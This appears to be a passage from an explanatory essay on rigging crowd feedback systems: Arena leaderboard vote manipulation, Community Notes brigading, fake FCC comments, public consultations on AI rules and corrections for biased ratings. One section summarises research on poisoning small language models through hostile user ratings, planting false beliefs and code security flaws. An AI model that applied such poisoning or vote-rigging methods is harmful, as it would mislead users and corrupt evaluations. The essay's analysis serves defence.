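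Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes against a strong favourite. Its strictest setting, which discards any vote against a favourite with an expected win rate above 70%, cut the gain from their attack from about ten places to six or seven. It also discards many honest votes for weaker models that happened to give the better answer.

Manipulation was still possible in late 2026. *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) predicts that its attacks would work on Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have about 100,000 votes each. The main text leaderboard had more than 5 million votes by then and would probably take more votes to manipulate. If the number needed grew in proportion to the total, 1,000 votes in January 2025 would correspond to about 3,000 now, but this is only a rough guide because the number also depends on the gap between the two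 models.

The same paper considers attackers who influence which models enter the ranking, or who ask questions mainly in languages that suit the model they favour. Arena would find these attacks harder to detect from voting patterns, because each vote could be honest.

### Hostile feedback in training

Rigged votes on Arena change a ranking, but hostile feedback in training could change what a model tells everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether people who can only send messages and rate the answers could teach a model something false. The study used two small open models with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were hostile.

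After training, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. It chose false claims about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the test would not have revealed the problem.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It generally did not repeat the claims about the animal or the news, even when up to 40% of the training examples were hostile. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it repeated false claims in 16% of its answers. But the attack did work on code. With the standard training set, 60% of the programs the model wrote contained the security flaw that the hostile users had rewarded. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make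 a model favour something it has already learned than to teach it a new fact.

The training method also mattered. The main results come from a method that learns from single ratings, such as a thumbs up or down. The paper describes the effects as comparable with DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, but reports much lower figures for it: 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

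One result suggests that honest feedback may not dilute hostile feedback very well. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1%, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. They did not test this with the much larger datasets that companies use.

Commercial training differs from this experiment in other ways. Every hostile example in the experiment went straight into training, while a company can remove near-duplicates, limit how much feedback it takes from one account and check unusual topics by hand. Meta's heart predictor learned from far more data, and Meta used its score as only one of several rewards. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test companies' private safeguards. Their results are a reason to filter user feedback, but not an estimate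 of how many people it would take to corrupt ChatGPT.

### Comparing the thresholds

| Target | Amount needed | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on 84 tweets in the UK | 5 accounts | Count of raters | More notes disappeared than usual, but the cause is unproven |
| Simulated Community Notes, no coordination | About 12% | Share of raters | No helpful notes published |
| Simulated Community Notes, coordinated attack on one viewpoint | About 20% | Share of raters | No helpful notes with that viewpoint published |
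| The same attack when honest raters are biased | From 5% to 19% | Share of raters | 90% of the targeted helpful notes suppressed |
| Simulated Arena, voting only when the target appears | 163 to 3,125 | Count of votes | One place up or down in the top five |
| Simulated Arena, voting in every battle | Hundreds | Count of votes | A higher rank |
| Small open model, 2,000 examples | 10% (200 examples) | Share of training data | Chose false claims about an animal up to 65% of the time |
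| Small open model, about 10,000 examples | 1% (100 examples) | Share of training data | Chose false news 73% of the time |

For an attack on one item, the number of honest ratings on that item is a better guide to its safety than the size of the platform. On Arena, moving the target model one place within the top five took votes equal to between 0.7% and 6.4% of those it already had. Although 1,000 votes are only 0.06% of the site's 1.7 million, most of that total was for other models. The five accounts on X could likewise be a large share of the people who rated a particular note, even though X has more than a million raters.

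The results also differ in severity. Two models swapping ranks on Arena is a much smaller failure than Community Notes publishing no helpful notes, so the system that the fewest people can swing isn't necessarily the most fragile.

### A brigade or a shared opinion?

People who sincerely agree can produce the same voting pattern as a brigade. If two people each rate notes on 84 tweets and both follow the same few politicians, they could easily have 40 of those tweets in common without ever being in contact. That overlap would look very suspicious if they were assumed to pick tweets at random, because two people picking 84 from 10,000 would have fewer than one in common on average. A fair test would compare them with other people who follow those politicians, much as Kumar and colleagues compared linked posts with similar unlinked ones.

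People who get downvoted have even less information. A gun owner who gets 50 downvotes in an anti-gun community can't tell whether somebody organised them or 50 members separately disliked the post. Either could drive the gun owner away, which would leave the community's votes even more one-sided. Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 Reddit users about discussions of gun politics for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*. Concerns about brigading and mass downvoting discouraged them from posting in communities that disagreed with them.

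Brigaders can also be sincere. One Weibo fan admitted that campaigns silenced fair criticism but thought it was reasonable to report personal attacks. But when 350 followers report a post without reading it, their reports are no more informative than a single report from the organiser who chose it.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes that X publishes from one viewpoint. In their simulation, this was a clear sign of a coordinated attack. On X, the share could also fall because the notes got worse or because honest raters became more hostile to them. X would also need some other way to decide which notes belong to which side, because the algorithm's estimates of notes' viewpoints can be inaccurate.

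Looking for unusual individuals has a different drawback, which is that it also flags honest people. The Google and university team tested a method that compares each person's votes with the normal pattern on Arena and wrongly flags about 1% of honest voters. Suppose 100 of 100,000 voters are attackers and the method catches them all. It would also flag 999 honest people, about ten for every attacker. Many would have unusual tastes, and removing their votes would make the ranking reflect a narrower range of opinion. An attacker who votes like everyone else in most battles could still avoid detection.

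## Do public consultations on AI behaviour avoid these problems?

An organiser can keep most brigades out of a consultation by inviting the participants instead of letting anyone join. AI developers have mostly done this, with about 500 to 1,500 people at a time. Outsiders then have little chance of rigging the result, but the organiser has a lot of influence over it. The organiser picks the questions and interprets the answers, and the developer decides which answers to act on.

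### What the developers asked people to do

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 consultation in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on one another's short statements. After voting on at least 30 statements, participants could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into a *constitution*, a list of principles for the model. They then trained a model with Constitutional AI, in which an AI model uses such principles to judge which of two answers is better.

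For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 conversations on contested subjects. Participants ranked four possible answers to each, explained their ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring its Model Spec, the public document that sets out rules for how its models should behave, closer to people's rankings.

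Meta holds community forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one held over a weekend in October 2023. Participants read background material, discussed 38 proposals in small groups by video and asked experts questions. They filled in the same survey before and after.

| Exercise | Participants | How the organiser combined the answers | What the developer reports changing |
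|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 people in the US | Agreement rates of two opinion groups, multiplied | An experimental model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | AI models and researchers inferred rules from the rankings, then OpenAI reviewed them | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Weighted survey results for each country | Disclosure, memory and a more neutral default |
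| Industry-wide forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Survey results after discussion | Nothing yet |

Meta also held a forum in 2024 with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The 2025 forum dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part alongside Meta, and more companies were due to join another forum in 2026.

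### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments. *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by the New York Attorney General, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

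Both sides submitted fake comments. Broadband companies paid $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment, for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. Most of the marketing firms that collected them had made up people's consent. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

A regulator is supposed to weigh the arguments in public comments rather than count them. Still, the number of comments was useless as a measure of public opinion. Identity checks would have stopped most of the fake comments, but not campaigns that organise real people, like those of the fan groups on Weibo.

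An invited sample makes both kinds of campaign much harder. Even if an organised group made up 1% of a survey company's panel, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of the group's members, and the group couldn't add more by sending out a link.

A sample of 1,000 is also large enough for most questions about opinion. If it is truly random, its margin of error is about three percentage points, far better than a count in which four-fifths of the responses are fake. But it is much worse at finding rare knowledge than an open consultation, where anyone who has that knowledge can write in. If one person in 1,000 knows about a particular way that chatbots harm people, a random sample of 1,002 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 503 has a 40% chance.

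None of these exercises used a random sample. Anthropic's survey company matched participants to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match them by race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the effect would be small, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, so the filter may have excluded a large minority. OpenAI accepted only participants who could read English.

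Meta's forum shows how much people select themselves even when the organiser sends the invitations. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 came. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, but weighting can't fully correct for an interest in AI. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Seven months earlier, about the same share of all Americans had even heard of ChatGPT. This matters because people who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious about the proposals.

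### Why 65% support can beat 76%

Even a representative sample can give a one-sided result if the organiser only counts votes. Polis is designed to prevent this by identifying groups with different opinions. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. Participants don't have to state their politics because Polis infers the groups from their votes, much as X's algorithm infers viewpoints from ratings. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, one about twice the size of the other.

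Polis scores each statement by its *group-informed consensus*, which Huang and colleagues call group-aware consensus. With two groups, the formula is:

consensus = agreement rate in group A × agreement rate in group B

Suppose group A has 800 people, group B has 200, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group A (800) | Group B (200) | Overall agreement | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 |
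| Statement Y | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

X wins a simple vote because 720 of the 800 people in group A and 40 of the 200 in group B agree with it. Y wins under the consensus rule, which gives the two groups equal weight regardless of their size.

Multiplying also penalises disagreement more than averaging does. Rates of 100% and 30% have the same average as 65% and 65%, but their product is 0.30, compared with about 0.42.

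Neither X nor Y would have made it into Anthropic's public constitution, where the lowest accepted score was 0.723. A statement needed about 85% agreement in both groups to reach that score. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern the rest. The level of agreement required partly answers this objection, because a bare majority was far from enough.

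The objection still holds for minorities too small to form their own group. Suppose group B contains 20 disabled people who all reject a principle that the other 180 members accept. Group B's agreement rate is still 90%. If group A also agrees at 90%, the score is 0.81 and the principle passes.

The rule also makes recruitment more important, because a few organised people can block a principle by joining the smaller group. Suppose the same principle has 90% agreement in both groups, and then 50 opponents join who vote like group B on everything else but reject this principle. Agreement in group B falls to 180 out of 250, or 72%, and the score falls to 0.65. The principle fails, although 86% of all participants still support it. An open Polis vote would be exposed to this kind of attack. Anthropic's was much safer because participants couldn't invite others.

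Chance could also have decided some of the close cases. The 275 statements left after moderation had at most about 139 votes each on average, since some votes may have gone to statements the moderators removed. About 49 of those would have come from the smaller group. With 49 votes, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about ten points, easily enough to move a statement across the line.

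OpenAI has tried a different way of combining opinions. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria from the 2025 study into a public dataset covering 986 prompts. Participants rated each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). To score a model's answer, the researchers weighted each criterion in the full dataset like this:

weight = average rating × fourth root of the number of raters

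If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2, or 10. Participants didn't see the criteria that others wrote, so each participant-written criterion has only one rating, from its author. If the author rates it 10, its weight is also 10, so one enthusiastic person can count as much as 16 people who mildly agree. The formula also doesn't account for whether support comes from people who usually disagree. Hitzig and colleagues also published a shorter version with up to four of the highest-rated criteria for each prompt, and they acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

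### Who chooses the questions?

On Reddit, the posts that get noticed first have a better chance of winning votes. In a consultation, the organiser largely decides what people notice.

Anthropic's team started the Polis vote with 21 seed statements of its own, seven of them based on the company's existing constitution. In earlier trials without seeds, participants were confused and proposed rules outside the project's scope. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since they were a small part of the final 275 statements. Their small share supports this view, but the seeds also showed the first participants what a proper statement looked like, and later participants then saw statements that followed that example. The team could have measured this effect by giving different seeds to randomly chosen halves of the sample.

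Moderation had a more visible effect. The team removed about three-quarters of the submitted statements, including duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks. Removing duplicates helps prevent one group from flooding the vote with the same idea. The team also removed proposals that a constitution couldn't put into practice, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Removing them made sense for training because new principles alone wouldn't let a chatbot contact the police, but it also meant the vote couldn't show whether the public wanted the company to build such a feature.

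The researchers then added statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they had 95 separate ideas. They chose that number to match Anthropic's own constitution so that they could compare the two. A longer constitution would have included more divisive principles.

Participants also drew on ideas they already knew. Most of the public constitution doesn't seem to come from any published source, but one principle, against injuring people "through inaction", closely follows Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. It may be a good principle, but people were probably more likely to suggest it because it is famous. Similarly, if a chatbot had been blamed for a suicide in the news the week before, participants would probably have proposed more rules about mental health. The published accounts don't measure the effect of news, but repeating the consultation several months later would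 give some idea of it.

OpenAI had even more control over the subject, because it selected every conversation and generated every answer that people ranked. Participants could write their own criteria, but only after ranking the answers and alongside six ready-made ones. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's responses. They also used AI models, with some human review, to remove unclear or irrelevant criteria.

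Meta chooses the forums' topics, and it chose the countries for the 2023 event. Outside experts check the background material for balance, and participants decide what to ask the experts. This gives some protection against slanted information, but it doesn't let participants change the agenda. In 2023, they could say whether a chatbot should remember their conversations or be available for romance, but the forum's 12 main questions didn't include, for example, whether Meta should offer AI characters to teenagers.

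### Agreeing on principles, disagreeing on answers

Anthropic's participants largely agreed with one another. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides.

The wording of the statements probably explains some of this. Hardly anyone will vote against "AI should be respectful", but people who support it may still want opposite answers to a question about abortion. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and didn't ask participants which principles mattered most.

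People disagree much more about actual chatbot answers than about broad principles. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, collected preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. Their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models. Agreement on broad principles is therefore weak evidence that people would be happy with the same chatbot.

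The conflicts are easier to see in OpenAI's criteria, which are more specific. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Even the shortened list, which is supposed to contain only compatible criteria, includes both avoiding personal opinions and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many parents would see that affirmation as a personal opinion.

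Some participants may not have had a view until someone asked, as happens with people who rate chatbot answers. Polis lets them pass, which is better than forcing a choice. But Huang and colleagues didn't analyse the passes, and a pass can mean that someone has no opinion or is torn.

Deliberation deals with this problem by giving people information and time to think. At Meta's 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. Agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in both countries, so participants didn't simply become more enthusiastic. Most of them didn't change their minds on these questions.

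Another 1,108 people filled in both surveys without taking part in the discussions. They came from the same pool of interested people, which makes them a useful comparison. The comparison is imperfect because only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the comparison group finished the second survey. The people who chose to spend a weekend at the forum may have been more open to persuasion.

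Once people have considered an issue carefully, their opinions also stop being typical of the public. Between the two surveys, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. If the forum works as intended, its members will know more than other people and may want different rules. A developer that follows their advice could reasonably say that most people would agree after a weekend of study, but not that most people agree now.

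### What the developers did with the results

Anthropic's experiment shows that a developer can train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility, which Anthropic's constitution lacked.

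Human raters found the models about equally helpful. The standard model scored 22 points higher on a second scale, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels that scale "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it isn't clear which model did better.

The public model was also slightly less likely to give answers that matched the political opinions of liberal or conservative Americans. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model declined to answer. These examples fit the public constitution, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed it.

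The public model was an experiment rather than a product. According to the Claude 3 documentation (2024), Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise to that model's constitution. The principle is about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

OpenAI's participants agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI measured this by comparing their rankings of answers with an AI model's rankings of the same answers according to the Spec. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. OpenAI notes that training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, which could have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Also, if OpenAI measured agreement on pairs of answers, as researchers often do, two unrelated rankings would agree half the time by chance.

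The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists OpenAI's responses. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because somebody could use it to target voters on a huge scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put this off until it had done more research and product work.

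OpenAI's refusal on political content is easy to defend. Participants considered one conversation at a time, and a single tailored message looks harmless, but the danger comes from sending millions, which the ranking task didn't cover. The example also shows, however, that participants had influence only where OpenAI was willing to accept their view. The company said it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules, and it didn't check with participants that its final proposals reflected what they meant.

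It is harder to tell what Meta's forums changed. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the 2023 event informed the company's approach to notifications and chatbot memory, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. Participants strongly supported letting chatbots use past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta already had a commercial reason to want this, because memory makes a chatbot more personal. Without knowing what the company had already planned, outsiders can't tell whether participants changed the decision or just agreed with it.

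Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that people wanted to approve an agent's actions before it completed high-risk tasks, but doesn't mention any product that changed as a result. After earlier criticism, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the findings. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says the lab would hold calls with past participants to tell them how Meta had responded.

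### Advice or control?

The best argument for these consultations is that they reach people other kinds of feedback miss. A thumbs-up comes from someone who already uses the chatbot and bothers to press a button, and it doesn't show what they think the chatbot should do for anyone else. Organisers of a consultation can ask that directly, give each participant an equal say and record their reasons. Consultations also produce rules in plain language, which, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, are easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of paid raters. People can more easily identify a principle they dislike in the public constitution than the part of a reward model that favours flattery.

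The main argument against public consultations is that the developer can ignore any result it doesn't like and still present the outcome as the public's choice. Platforms have used flags in much the same way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes collective alignment as one of the mechanisms that "help keep humanity in control" of AI and its behaviour. That claim is too strong for a survey of about 1,000 people in which OpenAI chose the questions and had the final say on every change. OpenAI did at least publish some of the proposals it rejected, so readers can disagree with its reasons.

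A developer could make its consultation more convincing by publishing the rule it intends to adopt before consulting the public. Outsiders could then count how often public input changed the plan. The developer could also promise in advance to adopt any proposal above a set level of support unless it gives a specific safety or legal reason not to.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. It could set its own agenda and decide questions that no company would put to a focus group, such as whether to slow AI development. But companies would need a reason to obey the assembly, and the usual way to make them is through a national government.

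## Which corrections from crowd systems work for AI feedback?

A consultation can help set a chatbot's rules, but the developer still needs everyday feedback on whether the answers are good. Platforms have tried many ways to make such feedback more reliable. Some suit chatbots well, but others work only if many people rate the same item.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Thousands of people may rate a popular post, but usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer. This is a serious problem for bridging, which infers people's viewpoints from their ratings of the same items. If Ana and Ben never rate the same answer, nobody can tell from their ratings whether they usually disagree. A developer can get around this by showing a fixed set of answers to many people, as OpenAI did in its 2025 consultation, but those people are judging answers to questions they didn't ask.

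In other ways, chatbot feedback is easier to correct than platform feedback. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are private, so users can't follow a running score, which weakens herding. The developer can also assign model versions to users at random. Platforms have less control over what people see, because they can randomise a feed but people will still send each other links.

Crowd flagging and AI feedback also differ in what people are judging. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) points out that a post either is spam or isn't, whereas people who vote or recommend things may want different things. Chatbots get questions with a right answer, such as the date of a treaty, and questions of taste, such as whether a wedding speech needs another joke. Scoring raters on their accuracy makes sense only for questions with a right answer.

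### Weighting raters by their record

Ghosh and colleagues wanted to identify abusive posts without knowing which raters to trust. Their algorithm looks for the pattern of agreement that best explains everyone's votes, which sorts the posts into two piles. The votes alone can't show which pile is the spam, so the site has to know one person who is right more than half the time. The algorithm then compares each rater's votes with the result, estimates how accurate they are, and gives their future votes this weight:

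weight = ½ × ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 1.10, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.20, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters who disagree with them. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time has a weight of −1.10 and is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, because the algorithm reverses their votes.

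In simulations with 100 raters and 1,000 posts, the error rate fell to a few percent even when most raters were only slightly informative. The method can tolerate a small share of colluding raters. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that spammers have a reason to rate honestly until the system trusts them, then rate dishonestly on the one post they care about. Simulated attackers on Community Notes benefited in the same way from honestly rating notes they weren't targeting.

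*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) uses expert checks to learn which users flag accurately. The study simulated news spreading among 4,039 people, using real Facebook friendships but invented flags. In each round, 25 new stories appeared and experts could check five. The algorithm mostly chose stories that looked false and were about to spread widely, but it also accounted for uncertainty about the flaggers, so it kept learning which users were accurate. The algorithm still worked when most users were spammers who were wrong 90% of the time. A version that treated all users as equally reliable got worse as the number of spammers grew.

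These results depend on each rater having a long record and fairly constant accuracy. Paid annotators and frequent Arena voters could have such a record, but most chatbot users couldn't, because someone who leaves a heart on one message in a thousand gives the developer almost nothing to check. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a developer would need a separate record for each subject. A nurse, for example, may judge answers about medication very well and answers about tax poorly.

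### Rating the raters

Slashdot, a technology news site, started with 25 trusted moderators, who couldn't keep up with thousands of posts a day. It then gave ordinary users limited power to moderate comments and asked other users to judge whether the moderation was fair, which it called *metamoderation*. An AI feedback system could similarly show a second person the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and ask whether the choice was reasonable, even if they would have chosen differently.

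Metamoderation, in which users review each other's ratings, is easier if raters give reasons. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, asked 2,936 Americans to flag posts using one of 54 forms. People felt they had more of a say when the form included a text box. The experiment measured how fair the process seemed, so it doesn't show whether flaggers' comments help reviewers make better decisions. Metamoderation also adds work, and using it to check thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would let strangers read private conversations.

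Comparing raters with the final result, as X does, is easier, but it gives them a reason to follow the majority. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied X after September 2022, when the platform began requiring contributors to have a record of matching the outcome before they could write notes. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, viewpoint became a weaker predictor of ratings. Controversial posts also received relatively fewer notes.

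The rule may not explain all of this. In November 2022, weeks after the researchers' cut-off date, the programme began showing notes under posts in the main feed, which could also have changed how people rated. But longer-standing raters shifted more than newcomers, which fits with them adapting to the rule. Paid annotators would face the same temptation if their pay depended on agreeing with colleagues. For example, they might choose the longer answer because they expected most colleagues to choose it.

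Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable. Their method first accounts for the note, the rater's usual leniency and their viewpoint, and then measures how much the rater's remaining errors vary. If one person's errors typically spread over 0.2 points and another's over 0.4, the first gets four times the weight, even if that person usually disagrees with the majority. The method predicted new ratings better than X's method. But predictable raters aren't necessarily accurate, and the method could give a high weight to someone who always follows a brigade's instructions.

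*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes another weighting, based on how much a person's ratings reveal about a note's quality beyond what their ideology would predict. An expert who spots a mistake that others miss would gain influence only after later raters came to agree.

The paper defends unequal weights by comparing the task to gathering information, where it is normal to trust accurate people more, rather than to an election. That is a good defence for factual questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the terms "extension", "evidence" and "authority" for the roles annotators can play. A doctor's rating should count for more when ratings are evidence about whether a medical answer is right. But if people have authority over how a chatbot should talk about their religion, accuracy is no reason to give some of them a bigger vote.

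### Trusted flaggers and expert audits

AI developers could also give priority to reports from experts such as poison centres, suicide-prevention charities or security researchers, as platforms must do for the EU's trusted flaggers. These reports would be most useful for serious mistakes that ordinary users can't recognise. For example, a user may well give a thumbs-up to a clear, friendly answer that contains the wrong drug dose.

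The high removal rates for some trusted flaggers suggest that expert reports deserve quick attention, but those reports don't show how common a problem is, since experts report only what they come across. A developer would also need staff to investigate them and a willingness to act on vague warnings like the ones OpenAI's testers gave about GPT-4o.

X gives some ordinary users similar influence. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X decides which posts to offer to AI note writers. X counts the requests for a note and considers whether each person's earlier requests led to helpful notes. Anyone can earn this influence, but it is harder for people who request notes on divisive posts because fewer of those notes get published.

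An audit measures how often ratings are wrong. Suppose experts check a random sample of 500 answers that got a thumbs-up and find serious errors in 60. The error rate among all such answers is then about 12%, give or take three percentage points, whether users pressed the button a million times or a billion. The developer should also check answers that got a thumbs-down or no reaction, because otherwise it can't tell whether answers with a thumbs-up have fewer errors than the rest.

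*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) similarly concludes that the number of items the organiser has to check depends on the share of raters who are reliable and how accurate the result needs to be, and doesn't grow with the number of raters. Some checking is unavoidable if reliable raters are in the minority, because dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' general pattern of ratings but promote different items, and the ratings alone wouldn't reveal which group was honest.

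Audits suit AI feedback well because a small team can check a sample of a very large crowd's judgements. Audits are less useful on questions where experts disagree, because they then mainly show how closely users agree with the experts the developer hired.

### Hidden scores and random assignment

Hiding scores until people have voted is easy, and the song experiment in which visitors couldn't see download counts shows why it helps. It makes little difference for private thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users don't see how others voted anyway. It matters more when a developer shows annotators their colleagues' choices or labels an answer "most popular". Hiding scores doesn't correct biases people already have, such as a liking for flattery.

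Random assignment keeps differences between users from being mistaken for differences between chatbots. If users choose between two versions of a chatbot, the version for programmers may get worse ratings only because programmers are harder to please. Assigning versions at random makes the two groups of users alike on average. This let Meta attribute the extra goodbyes to training on heart reactions. Random assignment takes little extra work because developers already run such tests, but it doesn't fix a poor measure, such as a score that flattery raises.

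Developers can also ask randomly chosen users for feedback, for example after one conversation in a thousand. This reaches people who would never press a feedback button on their own. Many will still ignore the request, but the developer knows how many people saw it.

### Correcting for people who don't respond

People who give voluntary feedback may not be typical of all users. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Of the 700 who are satisfied, 1% press thumbs-up, and of the 300 who are dissatisfied, 4% press thumbs-down.

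| | Users | Share who press | Presses | Presses ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 700 | 1% | 7 | 700 |
| Dissatisfied | 300 | 4% | 12 | 300 |

The raw result is 7 up and 12 down, so 63% of the feedback is negative even though 70% of users are satisfied. Dividing each count by its response rate recovers the true numbers, because each thumbs-up represents 100 satisfied users and each thumbs-down represents 25 dissatisfied users.

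The response rates are hard to know. To calculate that 1% of satisfied users press the button, the developer has to know how many users are satisfied, which is what it wanted to find out. It would also see 7 and 12 presses if everyone pressed at a rate of 1.9% and only 368 of the 1,000 were satisfied, and it can't tell from the button data which explanation is right.

A survey could help the developer estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users press the feedback buttons. If it asked 50,000 randomly chosen users and all of them answered, it would find about 35,000 satisfied people, 350 of whom had pressed thumbs-up, and 15,000 dissatisfied people, 600 of whom had pressed thumbs-down. It could then use these rates, 1% and 4%, to interpret later feedback. In practice, many people would ignore the survey, perhaps the same ones who ignore the buttons.

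The rates also change. Suppose an update makes the chatbot warmer, and satisfied users become twice as likely to press thumbs-up. There are now 14 presses, and dividing by the old rate gives 1,400 satisfied people out of 1,000. That total is obviously impossible, but smaller changes in both rates could cancel out and go unnoticed. Rates probably also differ between a chat about a break-up and a request for a spreadsheet formula, so one pair of rates for the whole product isn't enough.

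Reweighting also magnifies the effects of chance and manipulation. With so few presses, chance could easily produce 4 or 10 thumbs-ups instead of 7, which would change the estimate to 400 or 1,000 satisfied users. One fake thumbs-up adds 100 satisfied users to the estimate. If some group never presses anything, reweighting can't recover its opinion.

Tschiatschek and colleagues include non-response in their model of flagging. Suppose someone reads only 20% of the stories they see carefully, and judges those correctly 90% of the time. A flag from this person multiplies the odds that a story is false by nine, while the absence of a flag lowers the odds by only about 16%. For someone who reads every story carefully, the absence of a flag would lower the odds by 89%. The algorithm can learn these differences because it has a record of who saw each story and experts supply some of the true answers.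 A chatbot developer also knows who saw each answer, but would still need expert audits.

### Alarms for sudden shifts

A sudden change in ratings can warn a developer that something is wrong. If users normally give 1,000 thumbs-ups to 100,000 answers a day, chance will usually move that number by about 30 either way. A day with 1,200 needs another explanation, such as coordinated voting, a wave of new users, a better model or a more flattering one. The change is easy to detect, but somebody has to read conversations to find the cause.

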